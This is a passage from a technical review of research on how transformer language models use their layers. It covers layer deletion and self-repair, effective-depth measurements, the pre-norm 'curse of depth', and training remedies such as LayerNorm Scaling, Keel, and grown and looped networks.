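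The repaired models provide some direct evidence of compounding. When two groups were removed, the sum of the performance losses measured with each group removed and repaired separately explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variance in the total performance loss. With six removed, the sum explained at most 44 per cent and in one case did worse than predicting the average. Su and colleagues attribute this to fitting each matrix on the assumption that the rest of the network is intact. A fixed matrix can't compensate for another missing group, but it can become less accurate when its input changes.

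The output loss alone can't show which layers, if any, took over after a deletion. To find out, an experimenter could adapt the tests on name movers by deleting one layer, then holding the layers whose importance rose most at the outputs they produce in the intact model. This should make the first deletion more harmful if those layers were acting as backups, but not if compounding errors were the whole cause of the interaction.

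## Measurements of layer contributions in the intact model

The wasted-depth explanation is a claim about the intact model, so researchers have also tested it by measuring what each layer adds while the model runs normally. Csordás and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion. Their main results come from the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. They chose mathematics because performance on it had dropped most in earlier studies that deleted layers, and because solving a problem in steps should require depth.

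### The change at mid-depth

To compare layers, they divided the length of each layer's addition by the length of the stream it joins:

relative contribution = ‖c(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The fall was largest in the attention sublayers.

The ratio would decline somewhat with depth even if every layer contributed equally. Each sublayer reads a normalised input, so before training they all write vectors of about the same length, while the stream grows with each layer. Training could enlarge the later layers' weights to compensate, but most models are trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. But if all the layers wrote vectors of equal length in unrelated directions, the ratio would fall by only about 1 per cent from layer 40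 to layer 41, so the sharp drop needs another explanation.

The direction of the additions changes at about the same depth. For most of the first half of the model, a layer's addition points partly against the stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. From the middle onwards, it points partly along the stream and strengthens what is already there. They caution that if a layer erased one feature while writing an unrelated one, this measurement would show only the erasing.

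The drop in size does not occur in every model. In the Qwen 3 models, the relative contributions of later layers dropped less, especially in the 14B model. The 32B model used all of its layers, and its early layers contributed less than its late ones.

A short vector can also have a large direct effect if it points in the right direction, so Csordás and colleagues had to skip the late layers to find out whether those layers mattered.

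### Late layers that matter but work independently

They skipped one layer at a time, let the change spread through the rest of the network, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

relative change = ‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

Here c′(l) is what layer l adds after the skip. They took the largest change over all positions and prompts, because a model might need some layers only rarely. They also measured how much the output probabilities changed.

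Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B substantially changed the contributions of later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, yet the late layers were just as important for the output probabilities. The late layers therefore do work that the current prediction needs, largely without building on each other's results.

Taking the maximum makes the weak influence between late layers more convincing, since even the most affected token changed little. But one sensitive token is enough to make a layer look important, so the other result is compatible with the finding by Lad and colleagues that most top predictions survive a deletion.

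The weak influence also counts against any large takeover in the second half of this model, because layers that took over missing work would have to change their output, but it doesn't rule out smaller compensation. A change of a tenth of a vector's length can restore much of a lost logit if it points in the right direction. McGrath and colleagues measured the effect along that direction when they found late MLPs in Chinchilla erasing less. Measuring direct effects during the same layer skips would show whether Llama's late layers respond this way.

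In a variant of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer at every position up to a chosen point and measured the effects only after that point. A layer's output at one position can reach later positions only through attention in higher layers. Layers in the second half now had almost no influence on later computations, apart from a few near the top, and had much less influence on later predictions than the early layers. Instruction tuning made all layers somewhat more important to later predictions, but the contrast between the halves remained.

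Results from the logit lens agree with these measurements. From around the middle of the network, its predictions quickly approach the model's final prediction, and its five most likely tokens increasingly match the final five. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the network gathers information and builds on it, while the second half refines the probabilities for the current token.

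They judge it wasteful to use half of the network to refine the predicted probabilities, because most applications depend only on the few most likely tokens. But pretraining penalises every inaccuracy in the probabilities, so the refinement is useful by the standard the model was trained on.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem in steps within a single pass, each step needs the previous step's result, so later steps should take place in higher layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing one token's residual stream at one layer with an uninformative average, which shows how far up the network the model needs that token. In arithmetic problems, Llama needed all the tokens until about the middle of the network, whether they belonged to an early or a late step. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear, but it also showed little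 use of the network's second half.

For whole datasets, they calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence e(l) on later tokens:

depth score = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score did not rise with the number of facts a question in the MQuAKE dataset requires the model to chain together, or with the difficulty ratings in MATH, a set of competition problems. Each level had 20 examples.

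Csordás and colleagues did detect deeper computation for later steps when they applied the replacement test to small models they had trained from scratch on arithmetic. This is some evidence that the null result isn't just due to insensitive tests, but they examined only four examples by hand.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the work to Qwen 2.5 models and found roughly the same effective depth on HellaSwag, GSM8K and problems from AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics contest. They also tested versions that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of reasoning, and these did not use more of their depth than the models they were built from. Hu and colleagues attribute these versions' better reasoning to the longer text they write, since each token gives the model another pass through the network.

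Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, partly disagree. They gave models short family stories ending in an unfinished sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", that a single token answers. Difficulty depended only on the number of relationships to combine, from 2 to 10. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for easier stories than for harder ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

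They also traced when information moved between tokens. They changed one relationship in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and restored the original residual stream at one position and one layer. If this brought back the original answer, that position still held the relevant information at that layer. In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers, so the model used more of its layers to combine it. The information also reached the final token earlier on average, but this second pattern disappeared in stories with more varied relationships.

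Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed such differences because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. This is plausible because a written solution to a contest problem is mostly routine words, so a harder problem may add more tokens without making the average token harder.

The layer at which a token first becomes the model's top prediction varies widely between tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) read predictions from intermediate layers with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which each have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at closer to layer 20. When Pythia recalled a fact whose answer had three tokens, the first token became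 the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12.

Some of these early successes are probably lucky guesses. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75 per cent of top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third at the output, and later layers overturned almost 80 per cent of those early guesses. If a model starts by guessing "the", it will appear to have settled on the right token early whenever "the" is correct. Such guesses are less of a concern for the later tokens of a factual answer, which are often rare.

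In a separate experiment without the lens, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues took the residual stream from a prompt about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it while Pythia was processing a question with options A to D. Pythia still output a letter after an early insertion, but output "positive" or "negative" after a late one. The model therefore determines which kinds of answer are allowed before it finishes choosing between them, so the later layers still have a role even though the options are already visible.

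Studies of fine-tuning also appear to disagree. When Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, deeper computation appeared only at the last one or two tokens before the answer, and they considered the effect superficial. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on family stories and found that answers to longer chains appeared in later layers. But they applied the lens only to the final token, where Csordás and colleagues had also seen a change. The fully fine-tuned models also lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training.

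The evidence for adaptive depth in pretrained models is modest. Where models do use adaptive depth, it is another reason average perplexity can understate the damage from deleting a layer.

### Whether deeper models take smaller steps

To compare models of different depths, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps that predict the residual stream of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They trained a map for every pair of layers and measured its prediction error. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model would match a layer near 24 in the large one. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

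The pattern is weaker evidence than it may seem. Any two models that move gradually from representing the current token to predicting the next one could match in this order. Anything new that the larger model computed would show up as error left over after the best map, and the position of the best match does not reveal how large that error is. Csordás and colleagues also tested only one pair of models and call for tests on more.

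Hu and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They defined effective depth in three ways: the layer where additions to the residual stream switch from opposing it to reinforcing it, the layer where the logit lens prediction's distance from the final prediction has fallen to half its maximum, and the layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap the final top five by more than 0.3. The table gives effective depth on the AIME problems as a share of all layers, with the base model before the slash and the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning after it.

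| Qwen 2.5 model | Switch to reinforcing | Half of distance closed | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (28 layers) | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| 7B (28 layers) | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| 14B (48 layers) | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| 32B (64 layers) | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.92 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share stays roughly constant as models grow, so larger models have more ineffective layers. Their figures for the larger models fit this poorly. By the first measure, the 14B and 32B base models both have 17 layers after the switch, so the 32B model's 16 extra layers all come before it. The same is true on GSM8K, and on HellaSwag both models have 20 layers after the switch.

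The share of layers counted as ineffective also depends heavily on the definition. More than a quarter of the 32B base model's layers are ineffective by the first measure, but only about 5 per cent are by the third. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. The logit-lens distance, for example, put the effective depth of the 1.5B reasoning model at 7 per cent of its layers on GSM8K and 89 per cent on AIME. A layer that is ineffective by any of these definitions may still be doing the refinement that Csordás and colleagues found to matter.

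### What similar residual streams show

The residual stream is a running sum, so its states before and after a layer will be similar even if every layer adds something entirely new. Yet pruning researchers often treat a layer as redundant if those two states are much the same. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) calculated how similar neighbouring states should be in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*.

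They compare layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same set of texts. If ρ(k) is the average score for layers k steps apart, their effective depth is

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), summed over k from 1 to L − 1

D is 1 if all the states are equivalent and L if they are all unrelated.

Now suppose that every layer adds an update of the same typical size, unrelated to all the others. The stream after j layers contains the first i updates plus j − i new ones, and its CKA with the stream after i layers works out as i/j. Layers 31 and 32 then score 0.97. Putting these values into the formula makes the denominator (L + 1)/2, so

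D = 2L / (L + 1)

For 32 layers, D is 1.94. No layer in this network repeats another's work, but reading D/L as the share of depth in use would imply that 94 per cent of the layers are wasted.

The scores used for pruning have a similar bias. In the same idealised network, Block Influence would be 0.29 for the second layer and 0.016 for the thirty-second, although both add the same amount of new information. A deep layer's low score is therefore partly due to the layer's position.

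Gahtan and colleagues measured D in 16 models on 10,000 passages of web text and compared it with this reference value. A positive gap means the states are more similar than unrelated updates would make them.

| Models | Layers | Effective depth | Gap below reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 1.4B (five models) | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% |
| OLMo-2, 1B to 13B (three models) | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% |
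| Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 27B (five models) | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | −18% |

Gemma is an exception only under the default measurement, in which a few very large activations distort the average over tokens. When the researchers rescaled every token's vector to the same length, all 16 models fell below the reference.

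They then asked what causes the gap. It remained after they allowed for the measured sizes of the updates and for the part of the stream present from the start. Allowing for the measured similarity between updates more than accounted for it, and the real states were more varied than this last calculation predicted. So the gap comes largely from layers writing related updates.

Updates that CKA scores as similar may not be repetitive. CKA ignores rotations and reversals, so a layer that exactly undid the previous layer's output would score 1, the same as a layer that copied it. The result is compatible with the finding by Patrawala and colleagues that neighbouring layers tend to oppose each other. It could also reflect many small steps towards the same prediction. Gahtan and colleagues explicitly reject interpreting a low effective depth as a count of unused layers.

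Effective depth is also a poor guide to which layers can be removed from a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, skipping the two layers ranked safest by a version of this measure raised perplexity from 4.6 to 662. Skipping the two layers with the lowest Block Influence raised it only to 5.8, so Block Influence remains useful for choosing which layers to remove, despite its bias.

### Similarity during training

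One version of the wasted-depth explanation is that the deeper layers are undertrained, for example because the pre-norm design limits what they can learn. If so, longer training might make the layers' states more distinct.

Pythia-1.4B fits this expectation. Its gap fell steadily from about 44 per cent after 2 billion training tokens to 26 per cent after 300 billion, so its states became less similar. This agrees with Garcia's evidence that layers in the same model specialise during training. The OLMo-2 models behaved differently. The 1B model's gap was already about 40 per cent at the first available checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens. The 7B model's gap stayed at 40 to 41 per cent between 412 billion and 3.5 trillion tokens, and the 13B model's stayed between 40 and 43 per cent from before training through 5 trillion tokens.

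OLMo-2-7B has a gap of about 40 per cent, and so does the same network with random weights. Training took the network from being unable to predict text to predicting it well, so layers can evidently learn a great deal while the gap stays about the same. The gap therefore doesn't show that training on trillions of tokens failed to put OLMo-2's layers to use.

Training does not move the gap in a consistent direction either. Converted to gaps, the random-weight results are about 43 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and about 23 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B. After training, Llama's gap is smaller, at 24 per cent, and Qwen's is larger, at 44 per cent. Nothing suggests that Qwen's layers became less useful as it learned. The checkpoint results therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim that deep layers are undertrained, but they do show that a stable gap can't be evidence for it.

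A higher effective depth doesn't necessarily make a model better. Gahtan and colleagues trained a small 12-layer model in which each sublayer shrank the residual stream to a quarter of its size before adding to it. Effective depth nearly tripled, but the model learned little more than how often each character occurs.

### Claims that require retraining

Observing a trained network, with layer-skipping tests where necessary, can refute the claim that its late layers do nothing, but it may not show whether fewer layers would have been enough. Two 80-layer models could both reach their predictions through small, related steps, with the same shrinking updates, similar streams and gradually improving logit-lens readings, yet differ in whether they needed that depth. In one case, a 40-layer network trained on the same data would have learned to take steps twice as large and done equally well. In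 the other, a single layer could not compute such large steps.

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper models scored higher, even after accounting for the width of the residual stream and the MLPs. This suggests that extra layers help, but the analysis did not control for the amount or quality of training data, and developers may train their deeper models on more and better text. Separating the effect of depth from that of data would require training models of different depths on the same data.

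## Training experiments that change how depth is used

Changing how a network is trained tests the cause of redundancy more directly than measuring a finished network does. If a training defect leaves deep layers idle, fixing it should improve the model and make deleting those layers more damaging. Both results are needed to support this explanation, because a change that only makes deletion more damaging may have made the model more fragile without putting the layers to better use.

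### How pre-norm could weaken deep layers

The best-known candidate for such a defect is the pre-norm design. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that it makes deep layers contribute less than early ones, though not nothing. Their argument starts with the growth of the residual stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if every layer adds a vector of length 1 in a direction unrelated to the others, the squared lengths add up, so after l layers the stream has an expected squared length of l and a typical length of √l. Pre-norm never rescales the stream, so this growth continues to the top of the network.

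The sublayers' outputs do not automatically grow with the stream. A vector of length 1 changes the stream by about a third of the stream's length after 9 layers, but by only an eighth after 64.

The next step concerns the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the layer's input change its output. For a sublayer that adds f(Norm(h)) to the stream h,

J = I + J(f) · J(Norm)

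where I is the identity matrix, J(f) is the Jacobian of the sublayer's own computation, and J(Norm) is that of the normalisation. Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, show that J(Norm) is approximately I/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the stream's entries. This gives

J ≈ I + J(f)/σ

As σ grows, J approaches I, and a small change in the input passes through the layer almost unaltered.

For the whole stack, Sun and colleagues derive an upper limit on how strongly the output can respond to a small change in the input:

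response ≤ Π (1 + A/σ(l) + B/σ(l)²)

A and B are constants that depend on the network, and the product runs over the layers. If σ² grows exponentially with depth, the product levels off, so very deep layers barely change it. Sun and colleagues conclude that these layers behave nearly like identity maps and learn little.

That conclusion depends on σ² growing exponentially, but the paper's lemma shows only that the growth is between linear and exponential. If σ² grows linearly in an 80-layer network, with σ(l) = √l, the terms 1/σ(l) add up to about 11.3 over the first 40 layers and 5.2 over the last 40, so the second half still has nearly half the influence of the first. If σ² doubled at every layer, the second half's total would be about 0.000002.

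A layer with a Jacobian near the identity can still be useful, because the vector it adds can change the prediction, as Csordás and colleagues found for the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

### LayerNorm Scaling

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling to slow the growth of the residual stream. It multiplies the output of each normalisation in layer l by 1/√l, so the sublayers in layer 4 receive inputs half as large as before, and those in layer 16 a quarter as large. In a 12-layer model with 130 million parameters, the variance of the final layer's output after 10,000 training steps was about 25 with the scaling, compared with about 175 without it.

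The researchers also trained larger models and compared several ways of controlling the variance. One was scaled initialisation, which starts some weights at smaller values but does not restrict them afterwards. The table gives perplexity, with dashes where they reported no comparison.

| Model size | Training tokens | Pre-norm | Pre-norm with scaled initialisation | LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
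| 130M | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 26.04 | 25.76 |
| 250M | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.98 | 20.35 |
| 350M | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | – | 18.20 |
| 1B | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | – | 15.71 |

In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, LayerNorm Scaling lowered the training loss from 2.69 to 2.50. Deleting deep layers from the 130-million-parameter model reduced accuracy more when the model was trained with the scaling than without it. Both predictions of the training-defect account therefore hold in that small model.

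It is less clear that slower variance growth explains the improvement. Scaled initialisation achieved 71 per cent of the perplexity gain in the 130-million-parameter model and 60 per cent in the 250-million one. But Sun and colleagues tracked the variance in the smaller model and found that, with scaled initialisation, it grew to a similar level as in ordinary pre-norm.

LayerNorm Scaling also does not necessarily move a layer away from the identity. It divides the layer's input by √l, which changes the approximation above to I + J(f)/(σ√l). With the variances just given, the factor multiplying J(f) in the twelfth layer is about 0.076 without the scaling and 0.058 with it, so the scaled layer is closer to the identity unless J(f) grows to compensate. J(f) could grow during training, because normalisation usually includes learnable gains that can cancel a fixed factor. The method may therefore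 work mainly by changing how training proceeds.

LayerNorm Scaling has not improved loss in longer training. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, about 45 times as many as the largest model in the table. The method gave a loss of 1.97 on held-out text, compared with 1.96 for ordinary pre-norm. It also lowered the depth score, which Csordás and colleagues used to measure how deep in the network the influence on later tokens lies, and the model's intermediate predictions approached its final ones at earlier layers. These results contradict the claim that the method generally makes models use more of their depth. They don't directly contradict the result in the 130-million-parameter model, because they don't come from deletion tests.

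Results from very deep networks raise further doubts about LayerNorm Scaling. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each method and found that LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. The paper promotes a rival method, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Post-norm and Mix-LN

The original transformer used post-norm, which normalises the stream after every addition:

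h(l+1) = Norm(h(l) + f(h(l)))

Post-LayerNorm keeps the stream from growing but weakens the gradients, the signals used to adjust each weight during training. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* estimates that the gradient shrinks by a factor of √2 each time it passes backward through a sublayer. In a 24-layer network, which has 48 sublayers, the lowest weights would receive about one 17-millionth of the original gradient.

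Li and colleagues trained two 12-layer models that differed only in where they normalised. In the pre-norm model, deleting most layers after the first did little harm. In the post-norm model, the first eight layers were the least harmful to delete and the last three were critical. This is good evidence that the position of the normalisation affects which layers a model can lose. But the redundancy moved rather than disappeared, because the post-norm model still had many layers that it could lose with little harm. Its perplexity was also slightly worse, at 26.95 compared with 26.78.

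Mix-LN is meant to combine the advantages of the two designs by using post-norm in roughly the first quarter of the layers and pre-norm in the rest. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 18.18. With Mix-LN, deleting deep layers from the 130-million-parameter model also reduced performance more.

Mix-LN is hard to scale. Li and colleagues had to limit post-norm to 2 of the 32 layers in a 7-billion-parameter model to keep training stable. When Sun and colleagues, an overlapping team, trained Mix-LN models on more data, the 350-million and 1-billion-parameter versions failed to learn, with perplexities of about 1,400.

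### Keel and the cost of deleting deep layers

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* proposes a more stable form of post-norm called Keel:

h(l+1) = Norm(αh(l) + f(Norm(h(l))))

The multiplier α equals the number of sublayers, L. Under the paper's approximation, the gradient passing through the whole stack then shrinks by a factor of (1 + 1/L²)^(L/2), which is very close to 1 for a deep network. Training remained stable at 512 layers (1,024 sublayers, which the paper calls layers).

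In 256-layer models with 3 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens, the average benchmark score was 55.5 with Keel and 52.3 with pre-norm. Keel's advantage depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and was only 1.0 point at the lowest rate tested. Some of the benefit may therefore come from steadier training at high learning rates rather than from better use of the layers.

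Keel's design also shows that small additions are not necessarily a defect. With 512 sublayers, it multiplies the stream by 512 before adding a sublayer's output. If that output is about as long as the normalised stream at the start of training, it changes the stream by about 1 part in 512. By the earlier estimate, the deepest sublayer of a pre-norm network of the same size would change its stream by about 1 part in 23. Every layer of Keel therefore starts closer to the identity than the pre-norm network's layers do, yet Keel becomes the better model.

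The deletion results are the hardest to reconcile with the curse of depth. The researchers deleted single layers from a pre-norm model and a Keel model trained on the same 250 billion tokens, and from two 80-layer pre-norm models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. Deleting the first layer destroyed all four models, but among the remaining layers, deleting a deeper one tended to raise perplexity more. The other early layers were therefore more redundant than the deepest ones. Deleting a layer raised perplexity more in Keel than in the pre-norm model, mainly when the layer was an early one.

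Sun and colleagues had found the opposite in Qwen3-8B, Llama-2-13B and DeepSeek-7B, where many layers beyond the 18th could be removed with little effect. Model size may explain some of the disagreement, and so may the choice of test. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU, while the Keel experiments measured perplexity on web text. A layer that mostly refines probabilities would seem unimportant when measured by MMLU accuracy but important when measured by perplexity. This makes it hard to argue that the deepest layers do nothing, but the early layers could still be wasteful.

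### Growing a network during training

Kapl and colleagues also tested whether a different training procedure could change how a network uses its depth without changing the final architecture. They trained a four-layer network, inserted four more layers copied from the middle, and continued training. They repeated this until the network had 24 layers. The copies began with identical weights but could diverge. They compared an existing version of this method, MIDAS, with their own, LIDAS, which copies layers from the exact middle.

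The table shows the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models. The last column is the average accuracy on simple synthetic tasks, such as tracking a variable's value through several assignments.

| Training method | Loss on held-out text | Word problems (%) | Synthetic reasoning tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 | 13.75 | 34.84 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.00 | 44.38 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07 | 40.88 |
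| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59 | 47.34 |

The grown models relied more on their late layers. On one variable-assignment task, the standard model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising until the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more than the standard model.

Since all of these models use pre-norm, pre-norm alone does not make late layers dispensable. It may still contribute, because a later study by the same team found that the residual stream grew more slowly in a LIDAS model than in the standard one. This suggests that the stream's growth depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture.

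The grown models predicted text about as well as the standard model and did better on reasoning. The similar loss is a problem for the view that ordinary training wastes the late layers, because using idle layers should have improved next-token prediction. It suggests that the standard model's late layers were already useful for prediction, but in a way that helped less with multi-step tasks. The reasoning gains were much smaller in the 360-million-parameter models, where MIDAS scored below the standard model on the synthetic tasks.

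Grown models depended more on their late layers than the standard model did, but they tolerated swaps of four-layer blocks much better, probably because many of their blocks began as copies. Reversing the order of four consecutive layers harmed them more than swapping whole blocks, so order still mattered inside a block.

### Looping the same layers

A looped model runs one set of layers several times, which should encourage computation that builds on its own results. In *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026), looped models had higher depth scores than the standard model, and their predictions kept changing until later layers.

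They were not better at predicting text. The table compares models of the same width, run either once or in a loop that passes through 24 layers in total.

| Distinct layers | Loss, run once | Loss, looped to 24 | Synthetic tasks, run once (%) | Synthetic tasks, looped to 24 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.29 | 2.12 | 16.58 | 33.84 |
| 12 | 2.01 | 2.07 | 35.42 | 41.22 |
| 24 | 1.96 | – | 34.62 | – |

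Looping the 12-layer network improved its reasoning score but gave it a higher loss than the same-sized network run once. Both looped models also had a higher loss than the standard 24-layer model, which does the same amount of computation per token but has more distinct weights. Greater use of late layers therefore doesn't guarantee a better model. Liu and colleagues suggest that new architectures may be needed to make layers build on one another. Judging by the grown and looped models, this could improve reasoning without improving prediction in general.

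### Shallower networks trained from scratch

The 12- and 24-layer models that ran once also test more directly whether depth is wasted. Halving the number of layers raised the loss by only 0.05, or about 5 per cent in perplexity, and did not lower the synthetic reasoning score. But accuracy on word problems fell from 13.61 to 5.42 per cent. The extra layers had some value, but they also added parameters, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

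Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, ran a similar comparison of models with 12 to 32 layers, choosing the best learning rate for each depth. The deepest model had about 2.6 times as many parameters as the shallowest, but its perplexity was only 1.8 per cent lower (13.47 compared with 13.72).

To count the layers that mattered, Muhtar and colleagues replaced each with the linear map that best reproduced its output. They called a layer effective if this raised the loss by more than 10 per cent. Their table counts all 12 layers of the shallowest model as effective, but only 18 of 32 in the deepest. (Their text gives a lower share for the 12-layer model, 0.75.)

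This count probably exaggerates the waste. At a perplexity of 13.47, a 10 per cent rise in loss raises perplexity by nearly 30 per cent, so a layer can contribute considerably without passing the threshold. A layer that performs an essential but nearly linear step would also fail the test. Another of the paper's measures, the effect of skipping a layer on later layers, includes division by the square root of the number of layers. If the average effect were identical in both models, this division alone would make the 32-layer model score 39 per cent lower than the 12-layer one.

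Muhtar and colleagues propose sparsity as a remedy. They use the term broadly for anything that reduces how many parts of a network interact, including:

- Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero.
- Longer training texts, which concentrate attention on a smaller share of positions.
- Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computations.
- Mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

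For a simplified residual network, the paper proves that greater sparsity lowers the upper bound on variance. The proof assumes that the weights are independent of the sparsity pattern, which the paper acknowledges is untrue when training creates that pattern. In the experiments, sparser networks tended to have lower variance and more effective layers. A 32-layer model that combined several of these changes scored 4.6 points higher on downstream tasks than one trained without them. However, each change affects more than variance, so this result does not show that controlling variance caused the gain.

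The pre-norm comparison in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* best isolates depth because it holds the parameter count at 3 billion. A network with 64 wide layers had an average score of 52.2, and one with 256 narrow layers scored 52.3. The wide network also had a lower training loss. Most of the additional depth therefore gave these models no overall benefit that width could not provide, although the deeper network did better on GSM8K (38.1 compared with 35.3 per cent).

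This is strong evidence of wasted depth at 256 layers, but most language models are much shallower, and it does not show that 16 layers would do as well as 64. Keel's score of 55.5 suggests that better training can make a very deep network worthwhile. However, the comparison did not include a wide Keel model, so Keel's advantage could come from better training at any depth.

### Whether training creates backups

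Researchers can also test the proposed origin of backup computation by making components fail more often during training. If backups develop because of such failures, the change should produce more backups.

Several training methods, including dropout and stochastic depth, deliberately disable parts of a network during training. LayerDrop skips random layers of a transformer during training so that users can later run it with fewer layers. LayerSkip drops later layers more often than earlier ones and trains the model to make predictions from intermediate layers.

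With a component missing a fraction p of the time, training minimises roughly

(1 − p) · intact loss + p · loss without the component

A backup lowers the average loss if its benefit when a component is missing outweighs its harm to the intact model, with each weighted by how often it occurs. If a backup lowers the loss by 0.5 when the component is missing, then at a dropout rate of 10 per cent it lowers the average loss as long as it raises the intact loss by less than about 0.056. If the component fails only once in 10,000 steps, that limit falls to about 0.00005.

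A model trained with LayerDrop may survive deletion without backup computation, though. Training could instead give every layer less to do, or spread the same information over many layers, and neither requires later layers to respond when one is missing. Survival alone would not show which of the three had happened.

Self-repair does not require deliberate failures either, since it appears in Chinchilla and Pythia models trained without dropout. In McGrath and colleagues' natural dropout conjecture, the failures come from ordinary training updates that damage components. While a component was damaged, gradients would strengthen others that could do its job, and these might keep the ability after the original recovered. But if such damage is rare, the calculation above suggests that training is unlikely to preserve a backup unless it barely worsens the intact model's performance or is useful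 for something else.

Closely spaced training checkpoints could directly test the conjecture that self-repair develops in response to failures during training. If it is right, components should sometimes lose their direct effect abruptly, other components should then take over, and their ability to do so should persist. Researchers could also disable chosen heads for short periods during training, then compare later self-repair for those heads and for untouched ones. Equally strong self-repair for heads that had never failed would count against the conjecture and suggest that self-repair is a by-product. The experiment would need to subtract repair by the final normalisation, which occurs whether or not a head has failed before.

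None of the depth-training studies described here ran either test, so the origin of self-repair in models without dropout remains open.

### Measuring self-repair before and after a remedy

Training methods that remedy unused depth could also help distinguish wasted depth from backup computation, but a larger rise in loss when a layer is deleted is not enough evidence on its own. The loss may rise more because the layer does more, or because later layers have stopped compensating for its removal. Deleting the layer while holding the later layers' outputs at their values from the intact model would separate these cases. The table gives the rise in loss for two invented examples.

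| What the remedy changed | Standard model, later layers free | Standard model, later layers held | Remedied model, later layers free | Remedied model, later layers held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layer does more | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Later layers stop compensating | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the first case, the standard model was making little use of the layer, which would count against backup computation as the reason the layer was easy to delete. In the second, the layer was already contributing to the output and the remedy only revealed that contribution, which would count against wasted depth.

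None of the training studies discussed here made this comparison, though Kapl and colleagues came closest. They measured how much skipping a layer changed later layers, and found that skipping the second layer of a four-layer block in a grown model strongly affected the next layer. But a large change could mean either that the next layer compensated for the loss or that it failed without its usual input. To tell which, they would need to measure whether the change raised or lowered the correct token's logit.

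The standard and LIDAS models would suit the test well because they share the same final architecture and training data and have almost the same loss, but depend on their late layers to different degrees.

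## Theory and small models of averaging across layers

A layer can do useful work and still be removed with little harm, even if no later layer compensates for its loss. Under ensemble averaging, the network in effect averages the contributions of many layers, so removing one barely changes the result.

### How averaging reduces error

Suppose each of L layers estimates the vector t that the output needs, and the network averages the estimates. If the errors average zero, are uncorrelated and each have an expected squared length of σ², the expected squared error of the average is

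(1/L²) · Lσ² = σ²/L

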